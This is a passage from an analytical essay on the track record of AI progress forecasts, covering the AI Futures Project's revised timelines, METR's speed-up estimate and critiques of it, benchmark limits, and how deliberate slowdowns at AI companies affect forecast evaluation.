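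The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was much more optimistic but gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

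A single surprise does not show that a 7% forecast was wrong. Many errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias. But mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue all rose partly because reasoning models kept improving, so the errors in forecasting them are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones. Todd also found that forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

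Optimists have made mistakes too. The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best model scored 74.5%. It also predicted that AI companies would reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, four months before OpenAI did. Moravec's first predicted date for AGI, 2010, passed without it. Anthropic has predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is only months away. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt restated that forecast in a form people could check and thought it unlikely to come true.

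The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, has counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened, but only after the deadline. An error in timing alone would make a forecast wrong on a question such as whether AI will reach human level by 2030.

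### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project is a good case for studying how such forecasts work because it publishes its reasoning in unusual detail and revises its forecasts every few months. It tracks several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which would take over a company's coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher would make all human AI researchers unnecessary. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone closest to human-level AI, would be at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

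The AI 2027 scenario was faster than the project's middle estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo already had a median of 2028 when the scenario came out, but considered 2027 the single most likely year. FutureSearch (2025), which worked with the project on the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters expected.

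At the end of 2025 the project introduced a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. The delay came mostly from a change in how the project modelled AI's speedup of research before that point, and less from new evidence.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. At that speed, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to 75%. The project's forecasts for the Automated Coder also moved earlier during the year.

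| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists several causes for the April change. New models had kept to the fast trend since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, so his judgment about the required time horizon accounts for roughly a third of his 18-month shift.

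In August the project added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

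log₂(19 / 1) × 5 = 4.25 × 5 = 21 months,

and gives May 2028. The full model arrives sooner because it lets AI's help with research speed up later progress.

Uplift, revenue and time horizons all led Kokotajlo to similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. The ranges were also very wide. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

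The project made its largest revision in November, in response to METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. The estimate implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that speed-up was under 4% even in the project's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. Lifland and colleagues now all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

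They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, while extending the speed-ups reported by staff gives mid-2028. Running their old model and keeping only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. Requiring those histories to also match a smaller estimated speed-up for May 2026 gives a later date.

Suppose the old model's 4% chance of a speed-up was correct, and METR was seven times as likely to report such a speed-up if it was real as if it was not. By Bayes' rule, METR's report would then raise the chance that the speed-up was real to only about 23%. Someone who accepts METR's estimate should therefore conclude that the old model was probably wrong, and has less reason to trust its next predictions. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

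### Objections to the November forecast

Critics of the November forecast dispute what METR's estimate shows. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the estimate covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect human-level AI to take much longer often think the obstacle is collecting data in other fields, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. This objection is strong against the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI but much weaker against the forecast for AI researchers.

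Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, it would have sped up progress 1.24-fold without any additional contribution from AI.

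Staff estimates of how much AI helps may also be too high. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up for the newest models, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. But they were asked to compare the newest models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so the 1.3 leaves out any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself. Using 1.3 as the full speed-up in the August calculation would still delay the forecast for the Automated Coder only from May 2028 to early 2029, provided the doubling time stays the same.

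The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed gain from reasoning training. If so, there is less reason to expect another acceleration. But the AI Futures Project's straight-line forecast assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027.

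Ramez Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trends describe the wrong kind of work. Naam compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Greenblatt had earlier estimated a gap of only 2 or 3 times between METR's tests and randomly chosen internal tasks, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. A constant gap would only delay a forecast. If time horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay it by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be much more damaging to the forecast.

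Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the critics and the project. He sees the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a lack of compute for experiments prevents any large gain, but compute could still become the limit later.

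### What accurate forecasts of test scores leave open

In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results for 2025 gave little reason to prefer either group's date.

People who agree about future test scores can still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about what the scores mean than about how fast scores will rise. If both think there is a 70% chance that a model will pass some test this year, neither should change their mind about human-level AI when it does.

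Tests also tend to leave out the work that AI does worst. RE-Bench, for example, measures skill at AI research with tidy problems that give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Sarma and colleagues add that leading tests often saturate within two years and that no AGI forecasts have been resolved, so even a forecaster who has predicted every test score correctly has no track record on AGI.

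Forecasts about practical tasks are more relevant to whether AI is nearing human level. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for the year, giving half of them about an 80% chance and the other half about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026), her blog, scored them in August. AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. It was unclear whether an AI could organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and no AI had come close to organizing a wedding for 100. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than expected overall, with mathematics far ahead and logistics about on schedule. She did not automatically bring forward her dates for more extreme milestones, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

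Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers pay for work they find useful. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even the optimists in AI Digest's survey expected. But a company can earn a lot from AI that does a few kinds of work very well, so revenue does not show how many kinds of work AI can do.

### When companies slow down on purpose

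Since late 2026, a flatter curve could also mean that a company chose to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and related work. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

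The six-week delay will be almost impossible to see in the data. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, much less than the margin by which Anthropic's latest model beat the trend. The delay also applies only to pretraining, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out, so other research can continue. The loss of 100 people from that other research could matter more, but outsiders have no good way to measure its effect.

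Deliberate slowdowns would make a plateau much harder to detect if they lasted longer or involved several companies. If companies are working at full speed, a year of below-trend progress has a probability of 0.8 under a plateau and 0.2 otherwise, and would raise the plateau estimate of the forecaster who ended at 18% to 46%. If there is instead an even chance that companies are holding back, and holding back also makes a below-trend year 80% likely, the probability of a slow year without a plateau rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The same slow year would then raise the forecaster's estimate only to 26%.

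Deliberate slowdowns also make forecasts harder to score. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which sensibly separates what the technology can do from what governments and companies decide. But if 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that could be because the project was wrong about the technology or because companies held back. Forecasts can also help cause such a slowdown, since the project uses its dates to argue for a pause.

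Companies could make slowdowns easier to interpret by publishing the planned and actual start dates of each training run, and how much compute and how many people they moved elsewhere. Forecasters could then compare progress with the effort that went into it. Falling gains would be evidence of a plateau if effort kept growing, but would be little evidence about the limits of current methods if effort fell too.
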